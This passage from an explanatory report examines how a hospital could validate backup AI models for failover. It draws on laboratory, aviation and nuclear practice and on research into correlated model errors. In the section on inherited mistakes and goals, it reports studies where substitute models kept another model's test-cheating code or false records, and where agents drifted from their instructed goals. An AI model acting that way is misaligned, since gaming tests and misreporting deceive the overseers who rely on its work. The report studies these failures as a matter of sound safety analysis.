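If Opus 4.7 were the validated model, failover to Haiku 4.5 would lower the service's performance by about ten points, roughly half the gap between the two models working alone. The full record helped the weaker models, but the stronger ones did better when they saw only the files.

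### Inherited mistakes and goals

A substitute can also continue something that the first model should never have done. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took over sessions where a weaker model had cheated on a coding test or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to repair the work and report the problem. The models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of the 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code, often after the new model had pointed out that it was wrong.

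Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that a model taking over a task can also inherit a departure from its instructions. Their agents ran an imaginary investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour environmentally friendly companies. The drift score was in effect the share of invested money that went against the orders. GPT-4o mini drifted under this pressure, but every newer model's score stayed at or near zero for 30 steps.

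Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

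Some of this was a failure to repair earlier work. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, many models invested new money correctly but did not sell the holdings they had inherited. Inherited drift was milder in a simulated emergency department, where models were told to put insured patients first and drifting meant ranking patients by medical need instead. There, only Qwen3-235B and, in one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

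The experiments used older models and few runs, and the investment test relied on a single recorded run of GPT-4o mini. Even so, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have passed a test that started them from scratch. The hospital faces a similar risk if a patient spends ten messages pressing for a higher dose of a sedative, the validated model begins to give in, and a substitute takes over. The substitute may go along with the request even if it would refuse it in a new conversation. Testing only whether a model follows instructions won't identify this problem, since Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its standing instructions when a user contradicted them.

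### Returning to the validated model

When the validated model becomes available again, the service can finish open conversations on the substitute or move them back. Anthropic's sticky routing delays the move back, while Salesforce's circuit breaker can switch models in the middle of a conversation. Moving back is a second handoff, in which the validated model continues from text the substitute wrote.

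Text from a weaker substitute can make the validated model perform worse. Besides the coding results above, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *New Model, Old Habits* that models tend to adopt the habits of whichever model wrote the history. On shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models mentioned the budget less often and checked its work less often after it inherited the smaller one's history, even though no one had told it to work differently.

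Summarising the smaller model's work before the larger one took over raised the average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below what the larger model achieved without a switch. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, a summary lowered the smaller model's score from 28.6 to 14.7. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend passing on the stronger model's text unchanged and summarising only the weaker model's. This generally worked better than the alternatives when the models switched repeatedly.

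A hospital with a weaker substitute should send it the full history at failover, then give the validated model a summary of the substitute's part on return. The software should leave the validated model's turns unchanged, because Anthropic ties each block of reasoning to everything before it, and changing an early message can invalidate later blocks or make the request fail. If the history is intact, the validated model can reread its earlier reasoning, except the reasoning behind any answer that a classifier interrupted.

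After a safeguard switches a conversation to a fallback model, a return to the original model may not last while the blocked request is still in the conversation, though Anthropic notes that editing the request often helps.

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by letting the substitute finish the conversations it is already handling and starting new ones on the validated model. For tasks that last hours, it may be better to discard the substitute's work. Ganz and colleagues calculated that abandoning Haiku's attempt and restarting with Opus would cost $0.90 per task and solve 79.2% of tasks, whereas continuing from Haiku's full record cost $1.61 and solved 69.2%. A restart is safe only if the substitute has taken no irreversible action, such as sending a patient a message.

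### Replaying stored conversations

Khraishi and colleagues recommend a "handoff regression" before an upgrade or failover, in which a candidate model continues stored conversations from the point of the switch. The hospital could run one as follows:

1. Choose stored conversations of the kinds that rerouting would interrupt. Cut each at a point where a switch could happen, including some in the middle of an answer and some just after a tool call.
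2. Have the validated model and the substitute each continue from the same point, through the real gateway but with a copy of the booking system.
3. Have clinicians score both continuations without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the results with a margin set in advance.
4. Repeat the test with the substitute's turns in the history and the validated model taking over, to cover the return.

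The stored history has to include the validated model's reasoning blocks. Without them, the validated model would do worse than it does in service, and the substitute would look better by comparison. Adding new conversations provides more evidence than cutting the same conversation at more points.

Replay is most reliable for the first answer after the switch, because the patient's next stored message was a reply to the validated model's answer and may make no sense after the substitute's. To test a longer takeover, the hospital needs staff or another model to play the patient. For safeguard fallback, the clinicians again have to judge the substitute against the assurance case alone.

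The hospital should run the replay while the validated model is still available. It should also record which model wrote each turn in live use, so that staff can check the first answers after every real handoff and add those conversations to the next replay.

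## What other safety-critical fields require of a backup

A hospital that replays stored conversations on a substitute model is testing it before it has to take over. Laboratories, airlines and nuclear plants have long prepared their backups under written rules that specify what an organisation must prove before relying on one.

### Three kinds of backup

An identical spare is a second copy of the working part. The evidence for the original covers the copy, so the organisation has to prove only that the two are the same and that the copy works. The spare protects against breakdowns but not design faults, because it shares them. In AI, the equivalent is the same model in the same configuration on another host.

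A backup that does the same job with a different design may not share the original's design flaws. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes such diversity as a protection against uncertainty, used in aircraft controls and nuclear plants. The original's test results don't cover this backup, so the organisation has to prove separately that it does the job well enough. Most substitute AI models are backups of this kind, though they may still share causes of failure with the validated model.

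A simpler backup doesn't have to do as much as the original, or do it as well, but the organisation has to prove that it can take over safely wherever the original might fail. At the hospital, having nurses read every message would be such a backup. The reduced service is called a degraded mode.

### Standby and switching

A backup in hot standby runs all the time on the same inputs as the main system and can take over at once. In warm standby, the backup is running but needs some data or setup before it can take over. In cold standby, it stays off until it is needed. Hot standby costs the most, while cold standby has the longest delay, and a fault in a cold backup can go unnoticed until an emergency.

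With a commercial model, the provider keeps the substitute running, but the hospital's own path to it can still go unused. That path includes the prompt, the code that reads the labels, the cut-off and the account's rate limit. McDonald, in *LLM failover is not cloud failover*, argues that prompts, tools and models change so often that a backup path nobody uses will be broken when it is needed, but gives no measurements. For example, someone might change the validated model's prompt in March without updating the substitute's, and when requests are rerouted in June, the service can't read the substitute's labels.

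For hot standby, the hospital would send every message to both models and use only the validated model's label. This would add the full cost of running the substitute but also produce a steady supply of paired results for equivalence tests.

The switching mechanism can fail too. Let A be the share of time the main system works, B the share of time the backup works, and s the probability that the switch works when needed. If the failures are independent, the share of time with no service is

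(1 − A) × (1 − s × B)

Suppose each model is down 1% of the time. With a perfect switch, the service is down only when both models are, which is 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the switch fails one time in ten, the service is down 0.109% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year. Most of that downtime comes from switch failures, so a more reliable substitute would hardly reduce it.

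A switch can also fail to detect a problem. Salesforce's circuit breaker, for example, counts failed requests, so it would not react to a model that promptly returned wrong labels. A switch can instead move a working service to its backup without good reason.

### Comparing two laboratory instruments

A medical laboratory may run the same blood test on two analysers. If one reads higher than the other, a patient's potassium can seem to rise when only the machine has changed. A US federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1281, therefore requires a laboratory that runs a test on different instruments, by different methods or at different sites to evaluate and define the relationship between the results twice a year. The rule is part of eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, from the government's online edition of its regulations. It covers all but the simplest tests. The guidance for inspectors, CMS's *State Operations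 Manual Appendix C* (2025), from the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, explains what they should look for. Together with the related rules, it gives this procedure:

1. Before reporting patients' results from a new approved instrument, the laboratory shows that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and measuring range. It also checks that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.
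2. The laboratory writes down how large a difference between instruments it will accept. CMS expects this even for two identical models from one manufacturer.
3. Twice a year, the laboratory measures the same material on both instruments. It can split patients' samples, use samples from an external testing scheme, or have staff test materials whose known values they can't see.
4. It compares the differences with its written limits and documents the comparison.

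The accepted way to show that a backup instrument can stand in for the primary one is to measure the same samples on both and check that the results agree within limits written in advance. The instruments don't have to give identical results, but the laboratory has to know how they differ. The weakness of this method is that each laboratory sets its own limits, which may be too loose.

A check twice a year would not be frequent enough on its own. On each day it tests patients' samples, a laboratory generally also has to run control materials, two of different concentrations for a test with a numerical result. The controls have to pass before the laboratory reports any patient's result. If they fail, it has to review every patient result since the last acceptable run.

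The hospital could copy almost all of this. Sending one message to both models is equivalent to splitting a sample. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* defines a "test system" to include the instructions, equipment and supplies as well as the instrument, just as a validated model includes its prompt, settings and safeguards. For daily controls, the hospital could run 20 stored messages that the substitute has always labelled correctly. If a hidden change made the substitute wrong on 20% of such messages, at least one control would fail about 99% of the time. If the change affected only 1% of them, the controls would have an 18% chance of catching it on any one day, so they can't replace the larger comparison.

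The review after a failed control may be the most useful part to copy. If the substitute has been sorting messages since yesterday's successful check, it may have filed about 270 of them without anyone reading them. Reading them would take nurses about nine hours, at two minutes each, but it would uncover urgent messages that would otherwise stay unread.

### A trusted controller behind an unproven one

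Aviation engineers sometimes want to use software that they can't prove safe, such as a neural network. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the unproven software while it runs and hands control to a simpler, proven program if necessary.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses list sorting to show how a proven program can back up an unproven one. The proven program is slow, and the unproven one is fast. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person did the sorting in place of the fast program.

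A flight computer often can't determine whether a command is correct, so Sha's Simplex architecture checks whether the command would keep the aircraft within its stability margin, and rejects it if the aircraft might become unstable. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal control software and a secondary controller based on control laws written for the Boeing 747. Those laws had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha's principle is that the normal software should fly the aircraft only within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

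The standards body ASTM published a standard for this approach in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the revision while it was still a draft that they were helping to write. A designer works through these steps:

1. List the conditions in which the unproven software is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds.
2. For each condition, confirm that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe.
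3. Where either is missing, add it or prohibit operation in that condition.
4. Set the monitor to act before the aircraft reaches its safety limit, leaving time for the switch and the recovery.
5. Build the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level of assurance that the unproven software's job demands.

The accepted proof is conventional certification evidence for the monitor, switch and recovery function, and evidence that they cover every permitted condition. The unproven software doesn't need the same evidence, so the manufacturer can upgrade it with little new certification work. This feature is the most relevant to rerouting because, if the hospital's safety claim depended only on a monitor and its nurses, the claim would still hold after the model was replaced.

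The fourth step can be difficult. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16, which then fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor has to act before it is too late, which means acting without certainty, but not so early that it takes control unnecessarily. The 2017 text reproduced in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence, and that repeated takeovers in one flight might mean the unproven software was not working properly. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers have to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

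A backup can fail when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so that a backup designed for the undamaged system no longer works. The hospital would make a similar mistake if its outage plan assumed that nurses would have only an ordinary day's messages to read, because the outage could come during an epidemic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. That would suit a backup that is hard to verify, such as a neural network, but it still requires a reliable check.

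### What an aircraft may fly without

Airlines can fly with some equipment out of order. A minimum equipment list specifies which items may be inoperative, for how long and under what conditions. In the United States it works as follows:

1. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list for most types of aircraft in use.
2. The airline writes a list for its own aircraft. According to NATA (2024), a US association of aviation businesses, this list can't be less restrictive than the master list.
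3. The FAA authorises the airline to use its list through a formal specification, as FAA's *AC 120-125* explains.
4. When something breaks, staff look it up and follow any maintenance procedure, marked (M), or operating procedure, marked (O).
5. The airline repairs the item within its time limit. Sassofia (2017), an aviation training company, gives limits of three days for category B, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Category D is only for optional or surplus equipment.

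A sample entry from EASA, the European aviation regulator, records such a decision in just five items: one unit installed, none required, a category C repair limit, a sign to warn the crew and an operating procedure.

The important evidence is gathered before anything breaks. When something does break, the airline shows that the item is on the approved list, that staff have met the conditions and that the time limit has not expired. The crew doesn't have to argue that the flight is safe, so people with a full aircraft waiting at the gate don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

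The hospital could write a similar list for its message-sorting service. The limits here are invented.

| What is unavailable | How the service may continue | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Validated model | The substitute sorts messages with its own cut-off, and nurses check a random tenth of those it files | 2 days |
| Validated model and substitute | Nurses read every message | 5 days, then extra staff |
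| Record of which model answered | Nurses read every message | 1 day |
| Fixed rule that sends poisoning messages to nurses | Nurses read every message | Until repaired |

To set the first limit, the hospital could divide the extra harm it will accept by the rate at which the substitute adds harm. If the substitute files an average of 0.5 more urgent messages a day than the validated model, and the hospital accepts one extra per outage, the limit is two days. Because the rate is an average, a particular outage could still produce two or three extra messages.

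A hospital can't repair a withdrawn model the way an airline can usually repair a part. In an outage as long as Fable 5's in June 2026, the hospital would have to move to the next row of its list after two days. Time limits also suit failover better than safeguard fallback. If a classifier reroutes requests every day, the substitute is part of normal service, and the hospital has to test it as thoroughly as the validated model.

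### Replacement parts in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants often outlive the companies that made their parts. EPRI's *Plant Support Engineering* (2006), from a research institute for the electricity industry, sets out how engineers should evaluate a replacement:

1. Determine what the part does and whether the plant's safety depends on it.
2. If useful, list the credible ways it could fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system.
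3. Find out whether the replacement is identical to the original.
4. If it is not identical, compare the critical characteristics, the properties essential to the part's fit and function.
5. Write the technical and quality requirements into the purchase order.
6. When the part arrives, check that it is the one specified.

Engineers can skip most of the comparison if they establish that the replacement is identical, so the definition of "identical" is strict. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's letter *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs* (1991), a part qualifies if the plant bought it from the same vendor at the same time as the original, or if the plant can verify that the design, materials and manufacturing process have not changed. A matching part number and a certificate are not enough. EPRI gives the example of a switch whose maker had replaced a phenolic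 resin with plastic in some internal parts. Engineers would have to evaluate that switch as a different item.

A model's name is like a part number, but a lower-precision version served under that name is not identical to the original. Similarly, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not consider parts made with advanced manufacturing technology to be like-for-like replacements, because their material and manufacturing process differ significantly from those of the original parts.

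When a replacement part is not identical to the original, the accepted proof of equivalence is a documented engineering evaluation for a particular application. A part shown to be equivalent in one application may not be equivalent in another. The supplier may do some of the evaluation. Constellation Energy's *NSSS Equivalency Certification*, a plant operator's purchasing requirement, calls for a signed statement that an evaluation under an approved quality programme found the replacement able to do its job in its end use. An AI provider would struggle to sign such a statement for the hospital, because it has not seen the hospital's messages and doesn't know which errors matter there.

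Operators don't always follow written rules. Between 1986 and 1989, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspected how 13 plant operators bought ordinary commercial parts and approved them for safety-related use. It found violations at all but one, commonly because the operator had not made sure the parts were suitable for their intended safety function.

A substitute AI model needs an equivalence test to compare its characteristics with those of the validated model, and an identity test to confirm, as with a replacement part, that the right one has arrived. A hospital that approves a substitute in January still needs an identity test in July, because the approval covers only the version the hospital tested.

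### What carries over to AI models

Side-by-side comparison also suits AI models well, but the hospital should also repeat it whenever either model changes. Otherwise, a change like Anthropic's switch to a different substitute model for biology requests could go untested for up to six months.

Time limits and rehearsed switching also apply here. The hospital could send one hour's messages to the substitute each month while nurses read them all. About 14 messages would be too few to reveal much about accuracy, but the exercise would test the switch, the prompt and the code that reads the labels. Even if all twelve rehearsals in a year succeeded, the switch could still fail up to 22% of the time. A year of weekly rehearsals without a failure would lower that limit to about 6%.

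Falling back to a trusted, simpler mode also works for AI systems if the main model can't interfere with that mode. Sha requires engineers to verify three properties of the backup: it is protected from the unproven software's faults, it takes over in time, and it works correctly despite those faults. A substitute model that takes over a conversation lacks this protection because the validated model's mistakes are already in the conversation. A nurse who reads the patient's own messages is better protected, provided that the screen doesn't show the model's label first.

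### What does not carry over

Engineers can list a valve's critical characteristics because the valve has a narrow job. A language model accepts any text, so the hospital can never be sure that its list of properties is complete. The NRC lets a nuclear plant verify a part for its most severe application and then use it in all the others. This shortcut fails for a language model because the model's job is so broad. A model that handles a difficult poisoning question can still mislabel a simple message about a rash.

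Models also have less stable failure rates than physical parts. EPRI describes a rubber seal that radiation would make brittle after 10 to 15 years. Engineers can rule out that failure if the plant replaces the seal every five years. A model's error rate depends instead on the requests it receives, and it can change overnight when the provider updates the model. The two-day limit in the hospital's list would be wrong as soon as the substitute or the mix of messages changed.

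Many machines also have a known safe state. An aircraft that has exceeded a repair limit can stay on the ground. But a blocked or unanswered request to an AI model can still cause harm. A refusal can leave a parent without advice about a poisoned child, and an unsorted message is safe only if someone reads it soon. The hospital therefore has to define its safe state by what happens to patients. It might require a nurse to see every message about an overdose within ten minutes, whether or not a model is running.

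The monitor is also harder to build, because checking whether a message is urgent is about as hard as labelling it, whereas checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. A simple program can check that the label is valid and the confidence is above the cut-off, but not that the label is right. If the hospital uses another language model as the monitor, it has to gather evidence for that model too.

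### Whether a simple backup is too weak

These differences lead to a serious objection to degraded modes for AI. People use language models because the work is open-ended, and nobody has a simple, proven program that can answer any question a patient might ask. A fixed rule may recognise the word "poison" but miss a message that a toddler drank "the blue stuff under the sink", and it may miss everything written in a language its designer didn't consider. On this view, only another capable model can serve as the backup, so the hospital still has to test substitutes.

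A backup has to cover only the essential functions. Sha calls for simple, verified components to provide "essential services". McDonald proposes a smaller model, or just rules and templates, that extracts a few fields and passes uncertain or risky cases to a person. During an outage, the hospital's assistant could stop answering medical questions, show an emergency number and forward each message to staff. For the sorting service, nurses could read everything while the fixed rule put likely poisonings at the top of the queue. The message about the blue stuff would wait longer, but a nurse would still read it.

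The reply is convincing for services that can hand the work to people. It is weaker if the open-ended language work is essential, as when a model translates between a doctor and a patient in an emergency and no interpreter is available. Such a service needs a second capable model, tested for that use, or interpreters on call. The reply also fails if the hospital has cut its staff so far that nobody can take over. If the degraded mode depends on nurses, the hospital must keep enough of them available and include their time in the cost of the service.

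The Boeing 777's design also suggests a limit on the main model. If the normal software should stay within the range its backup can handle, the hospital's assistant should not start anything its backup can't safely take over. It could answer a question about a leaflet, since an outage would only delay the answer. It should not guide someone through reducing a sedative over several weeks unless a nurse or pharmacist has the plan and can continue it on the day the models fail.

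## Whether the validated model and its substitute fail together

Rerouting requests when the validated model fails helps only if the same problem doesn't also stop or mislead the substitute. When one cause makes both the main system and its backup fail, it is called a common-cause failure. For example, a power cut can stop two models in the same data centre, and an oddly worded message can mislead two models trained on similar text.

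An equivalence test favours a substitute that behaves like the validated model. The closest match is a copy, which makes the same mistakes. A hospital that wants protection from the validated model's mistakes needs a substitute that makes its mistakes on different messages, even though this adds churn.

Which of these is better for the hospital depends on what has gone wrong. If the hospital has lost service, a near-copy on another company's machines helps, because it restores answers of a kind the hospital has already tested. If the validated model is running but giving wrong answers, the near-copy will usually give wrong answers too.

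### Programs written independently

Engineers studied this problem in ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, which should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two US universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

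The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on all of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

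About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume independent failures can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works.

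Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

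The first term is the result for independent programs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice some shared failures are almost certain.

Suppose two models each get 5% of the hospital's 10,000 monthly messages wrong, or 500. If all messages were equally hard, both models would be wrong on the same 25 messages (0.25%). Suppose instead that 1,000 of the messages are hard, and each model gets 41% of these wrong and 1% of the rest. Each model still makes 500 errors, but both are now wrong on the same 169 or so messages (1,000 × 0.41² + 9,000 × 0.01²), nearly seven times as many.

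Littlewood and Miller extended this model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs that teams deliberately develop by different methods, and showed that this lowers the chance of shared failure. If a different 1,000 messages were hard for the hospital's second model, both models would be wrong on only about nine messages, fewer than if their errors were independent. The benefit depends on different messages being hard for each model, which choosing another developer doesn't guarantee.

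### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

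Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence for the method. But more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Majority voting is good at overriding one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

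### How often two language models are wrong together

The overlap between two models' errors depends on how often each is wrong and on the correlation between their errors, ρ. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

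share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

One study estimated the correlation between pairs of models, using 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. The average was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These figures come from small classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from written answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared right and wrong answers from 15 commercial and open models. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of general and mathematical questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

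The table applies these correlations to two models that each get 500 of 10,000 messages wrong, with counts rounded to the nearest five.

| Correlation | Where it was found | Messages both get wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 25 | 5% |
| 0.26 | Different families, Gorbett and colleagues | 150 | 30% |
| 0.36 | Same family, Gorbett and colleagues | 195 | 39% |
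| 0.46 | Different families, Chen | 245 | 49% |
| 0.53 | Same family, Chen | 275 | 55% |
| 1 | Perfect copy | 500 | 100% |

Choosing a substitute from another family therefore reduces the overlap in errors, but much less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. It can also be the worse choice if the other family's model is less accurate. With a correlation of 0.26, a model that got 8% of the messages wrong would share about 195 errors with the validated model. A same-family substitute with a 5% error rate would share as many but make 300 fewer errors in total.

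Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors. With one type of classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type, the share was slightly higher in cross-family pairs. The models' accuracy varied so much that it mattered more than the correlation between their errors.

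Correlation matters more when both models are accurate. In the 0.26 row of the table, chance explains only 25 of the 150 shared errors. A hospital with two accurate models could therefore gain more from mixing families than this study suggests, as long as it doesn't give up accuracy to do so.

The hospital can use the paired results from its equivalence test to measure how often both models miss the same message. In its trial on 100 urgent messages, the validated model missed ten and the substitute missed 16, with six misses in common. If the misses were independent, the expected number in common would be 1.6. The correlation between the models' misses is about 0.4, although six shared misses are too few for a precise estimate.

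### When every available model is wrong

Pairwise correlations are not enough to show how often three or more models all fail together. Chen proves that two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model in the group fails at once. A hospital with two substitutes therefore has to count the messages that all three models get wrong.

Chen did this for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The best single model was wrong on 16.4% of the problems, and on about a third of those, the other 66 models were wrong too. An error in the answer key or the marking program would also look like a shared failure. Chen had to rescore the stored answers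 after finding that an earlier program had marked some models unfairly.

Whether the models all failed on the same question also depended on the form of the answer. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the choices, and every model failed the same ten of the 79 questions that AI judges could mark. When many models choose from a few options, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a list of substitutes look safer than it would be for open questions from patients.

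Even when another model has the right answer, the service has to identify that model. Chen tested several routers on a separate set of questions with 15 models, and none did reliably better than always using the best overall model. One router, GPT-5 mini, was given a description of every model's strengths and still chose the best overall model for every question.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

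A hospital might trust a label more if two models agree on it, even when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

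On the Hugging Face data, this agreement was about seven points higher if the models came from the same company and eight points higher if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the developer and architecture differed. Replacing both models with better ones would therefore reduce errors, but the remaining errors would tend to be more alike.

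This measure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. It is also uninformative for the hospital's sorting service, because with only two labels, urgent and routine, two wrong models always give the same answer. The measure is more relevant to the hospital's assistant, which can be wrong in many ways.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark other models. This gave less accurate models too high a score, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the marking model had made the same mistake. A hospital that used its validated model to mark the substitute would make this error, and every mistake the two models shared would make the substitute look more equivalent. The hospital has to mark both models against the nurses' decisions.

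In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, but it measures something different. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events, and calculated the error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work almost as a single forecaster.

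Part of this correlation would exist even between excellent forecasters. If two of them each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7, although neither made a mistake. Unpredictability doesn't fully explain the correlation, because a community of human forecasters did much better on the same questions and all three models leaned towards "yes". The 0.77 figure doesn't belong in the table above, which uses only right and wrong answers. The three models are also now old.

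### Retrying a failed request on the substitute

Some services send a request to the substitute when a check rejects the first model's answer. How often the substitute helps then depends directly on how often both models fail on the same requests. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built such a service to catch invented Python package names, which attackers can register and use to distribute harmful code. Llama 3.1 8B wrote programs for 300 requests, and a detector looked for packages that didn't exist or seemed suspicious. If the detector rejected two attempts, the request went to the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

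The larger model ran on 85 rejected requests, produced an acceptable program for 14 (16.5%), and failed on the other 71. Raj and Sahu therefore recommend a substitute from another family, but they tested only this pair of models, so the experiment doesn't show that another family would have done better.

The 84% repeat rate is also a poor estimate of the overlap on ordinary requests. The smaller model had already failed twice on each of the 85 requests, and Raj and Sahu had written about a third of the original 300 to provoke invented names. They ran the larger model only on those 85, so its normal failure rate is unknown and nobody can calculate a correlation between the two models' failures.

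Some of the repeated failures may have been correct programs. The detector flagged the name `pil` most often, but correct programs use that name to import Pillow, an image library. Any substitute that wrote the same line could set off the same false alarm. In that case the common cause is the detector, and the remedy is to repair it.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Models that make different errors can still go down at the same time. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted that day, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that such outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to have one at once.

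Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation:

- **Anthropic** blamed an infrastructure issue that caused errors in several Claude models, on its website and through the API, until 9:16 a.m. Pacific Time.
- **OpenAI** reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. It recorded another period of errors later.
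- **SpaceXAI**, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. A link between the Claude and Grok failures is plausible because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg story, adds that Google also has a computing agreement with SpaceX. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners it had affected, and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault.

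Failover itself might also have spread the outage. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) mentions a theory that users who left one service overloaded the next. The theory is unproven, but any hospital faces this risk if its substitute is also the obvious choice for thousands of other customers, because their requests will arrive at the same time as its own.

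According to The AI Downside's account of the status page, the Claude incident began at 6:26 a.m. Pacific Time and affected Fable 5.1 and several Opus models, but the smaller Sonnet model kept working. A hospital that switched from Opus to Sonnet might have stayed in service without leaving Anthropic. The reports list ChatGPT and Codex among OpenAI's affected products but not its API, so switching to OpenAI's API might also have worked.

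Even a small shared cause of failure can account for most of the time that both models are down. If two models are each down 1% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime comes from a shared cause, they are down at the same time for about nine and a half hours a year, compared with 53 minutes if their failures were unrelated. The hospital should therefore ask each provider which data centres and network companies it depends on, though a provider may not answer.

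### The withdrawal of Fable 5

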